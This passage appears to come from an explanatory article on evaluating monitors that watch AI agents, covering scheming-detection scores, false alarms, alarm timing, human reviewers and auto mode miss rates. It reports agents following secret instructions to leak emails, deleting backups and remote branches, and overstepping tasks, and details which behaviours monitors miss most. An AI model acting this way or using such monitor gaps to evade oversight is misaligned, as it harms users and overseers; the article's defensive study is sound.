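Each monitor was a prompted language model that read the messages, tool calls and results, but not the agent's reasoning, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three models and chose the combinations that did best on the synthetic traces. They then tested these on 7,500 sessions in which agents had run real code in sandboxes. In half of these sessions, the agent had a secret instruction, such as to forward sensitive emails to an outsider. A program checked whether the agent had followed the instruction.

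The paper measures detection at low false-alarm rates. If *D*(*f*) is the share of scheming sessions that the monitor detects when its false-alarm rate is *f*, the score is:

$$\text{partial AUROC} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2} D(f)\, df$$

This is the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1. The monitor chosen on STRIDE traces scored 0.866 in the sandbox sessions, and the one chosen on Gloom traces scored 0.853. Monitors chosen without using any real incident can detect most of this behaviour, at least if the company can tolerate some false alarms.

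When Storf and colleagues tuned the best prompts further on synthetic traces, the results in the sandbox mostly stayed the same or got worse. They suspect the tuning had begun to exploit quirks of the synthetic data. The one clear exception was a prompt they had refined by hand on STRIDE traces. But the synthetic data can't explain all of the remaining misses, because a monitor tuned on 1,000 sandbox sessions scored only 0.81. That comparison used a limited tuning procedure and only some of the sandbox settings.

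Agents given a secret instruction failed to carry it out in about 49% of sessions, and the test set leaves those sessions out. A company would want to know about a failed attempt to forward sensitive emails, but these scores don't show whether the monitors would detect one.

### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose 10 sessions in 10,000 involve misbehaviour. The monitor detects 90% of bad sessions and raises a false alarm in 1% of good ones:

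$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one alarm in twelve is real. In a test set like Storf and colleagues', where half of the sessions are bad, the same monitor would produce 4,500 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms in a balanced test therefore doesn't predict the share reviewers will see in use. A team should estimate that share by applying the test's detection and false-alarm rates to the rate of misbehaviour it expects.

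For at least half of the company's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.09%. To show a rate that low, the team would need about 3,300 ordinary sessions without a false alarm. A 20% rate, the upper end of the range in Storf and colleagues' score, would mean almost 2,000 false alarms.

Checking each alarm a second time can reduce false alarms, but it usually increases misses. Auto mode works in two stages, and the blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for them. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

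Those rates are per tool call. If false alarms were independent, a session of 100 calls would contain at least one about a third of the time:

$$1 - 0.996^{100} \approx 0.33$$

A supplier who quotes 0.4% and a customer who counts interrupted sessions could both be right and still disagree by a factor of 80.

When Anthropic searched its own records for further incidents, it faced the same problem on a much larger scale. A crude first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, too many for anyone to read by hand. Claude reviewed these and found only the incidents that the company already knew about, which involved seven runs.

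### How many test sessions are enough?

If a monitor catches 20 bad sessions out of 20, its true miss rate could still be 14%. A monitor with miss rate *m* catches all 20 with probability (1 − *m*)²⁰, and this falls to 5% when:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If the monitor catches 20 out of 20, the test rules out only miss rates above 14% at 95% confidence. With one miss in 20, the limit rises to 22%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 catches out of 59, and for 1% it needs 299 out of 299.

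Published rates can be just as uncertain. Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent. Twenty reruns of the refund fraud are closer to one test than to 20. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each on Claude models with auto mode on. All 720 attempts on each model failed. If the attempts were all independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But if the ten repeats of an attack always end the same way, there are only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4%.

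That evaluation also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With auto mode and other safeguards off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

A team comparing two monitors should run both on the same sessions and look at the sessions where they disagree. This takes fewer sessions than comparing two separate percentages, and the disagreements show whether the monitors make the same mistakes.

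### Score the timing of alarms

In the disk session, the agent makes its bad plan at step 2, has its last real chance to reconsider at step 6 and deletes the backups at step 7. Suppose the monitor works by making the agent reconsider. An alarm can then count in one of four ways:

- At step 1, it is a false alarm, because nothing has gone wrong yet.
- From step 2 to step 6, it is a timely catch.
- From step 7 on, it is a late catch, which may help with the clean-up but doesn't save the backups.
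- If there is no alarm, the monitor has missed the failure.

Counting every alarm before the deadline as a hit rewards a monitor that always fires. The table compares three invented monitors on many copies of the eight-step disk session and on clean sessions of the same length.

| Monitor | Any alarm by step 6 | First alarm from step 2 to step 6 | Clean sessions with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fires at step 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
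| Fires at random, with a 20% chance at each step | 74% | 54% | 83% |
| Fires at step 4 in 80% of bad sessions and 5% of clean ones | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The useless monitor scores highest on the first measure and also gives the longest warning. Counting alarms only from the first wrong step corrects this, but the random monitor still scores 54%. Longer sessions would make the first measure worse, because a random monitor would have more chances to fire before anything goes wrong. The timing score should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate on clean sessions.

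This can happen with real monitors too. Anthropic ran the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its released models on the three incidents. They flagged each one within the first 7,000 tokens, before processing anything but the instructions, which described an offensive exercise. The classifiers would have stopped the incidents, but they would also stop every legitimate exercise of this kind, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such exercises. When it scored the actions without the instructions, the classifiers flagged over 40% of the turns in each trace, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

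Timing is easiest to score on planted errors, because the team knows which step it inserted. STRIDE's generating model also lists the messages that contain the scheming. But Storf and colleagues tested their monitors only on completed sessions, so their scores don't measure timing.

The monitor's speed also matters. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor OpenAI was using for its internal coding agents in March 2026 reviewed actions after they had happened, but lower latency could eventually allow checks beforehand. A team should measure the time from the wrong step to when a person or program can intervene, because an alarm at step 6 is useless if the deletion runs before the monitor finishes its review.

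### Test the human reviewers too

Most monitors pass their alarms to a person, who can also miss bad sessions. If the monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and the reviewer recognises only half of those, together they catch 45%.

Anthropic tested people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. It paid 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

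The testers' catch rate also fell over a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding the human to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, which is well below their overall rate. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

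The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode refused in the study, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the low catch rate fits the behavior of real users, who approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Many of those plans may have been unsuitable for reasons unrelated to safety, but people evidently read some requests more carefully than others.

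Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have done different kinds of work in each. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm is overall.

Someone reviewing an alarm knows that something has looked suspicious, unlike someone approving a request in the middle of other work. But when 11 alarms in 12 are false, reviewers may get used to dismissing them. A company can measure this by adding known bad sessions to the review queue, some at the start of a shift and some near the end. It should tell reviewers that it occasionally adds such sessions, but not when.

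### Will real misbehaviour look like the test?

The biggest uncertainty is whether the deployed agent will misbehave in the way the test assumes. Several groups have tested auto mode on different kinds of behaviour, and their results show how much this can matter.

| Test behaviour | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks planted in real coding sessions, after Anthropic's improvements | Not stated | 7% |
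| Dangerous commands in the study of human testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which the agent overstepped | 52 | 17% |
| Unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation in which the user's aim was clear but the task's limits or risks were not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in this evaluation, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. A Claude model judged which actions were unauthorised, with some human checking, and other judges might have classified some actions differently.

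Anthropic changed auto mode between some of these tests, so the rows don't all describe the same version. But the 14-fold difference is probably due mostly to the behaviour each test used. Sending secrets to an outsider is obviously wrong, whereas the 52 real actions came from ordinary work that had gone too far, and such actions look much more like legitimate work. In one example of this kind from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code project.

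Griffin, Makins and colleagues reported in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (November 2026) that a monitor's measured miss rate depends strongly on how testers produced the misbehaviour, so testers can't assume it will match the miss rate in deployment.

A team should therefore report a separate miss rate for each source instead of averaging them. An average would depend mainly on how many cases the team had from each source, and synthetic cases are the easiest to produce. For the support agent, the most informative cases are probably refunds that look almost justified, each paired with a similar refund that company policy allows. The team also has to repeat the test when it changes the agent's model, because the new model may go wrong in ways that the old incidents don't cover.

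Sessions from real use can provide a further check, but reading a random sample of them isn't enough. In the example with 10 bad sessions in 10,000, the monitor misses one. That session is among almost 9,900 that raised no alarm, so reviewers who read 300 of those have a 3% chance of finding it.

Reports from people who noticed a problem independently are a better source. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. The article doesn't give the number of employee reports, and employees are most likely to report misbehaviour that is easy to see. A company can make this comparison from the monitor's first day if it collects reports without telling people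 what the monitor has flagged.
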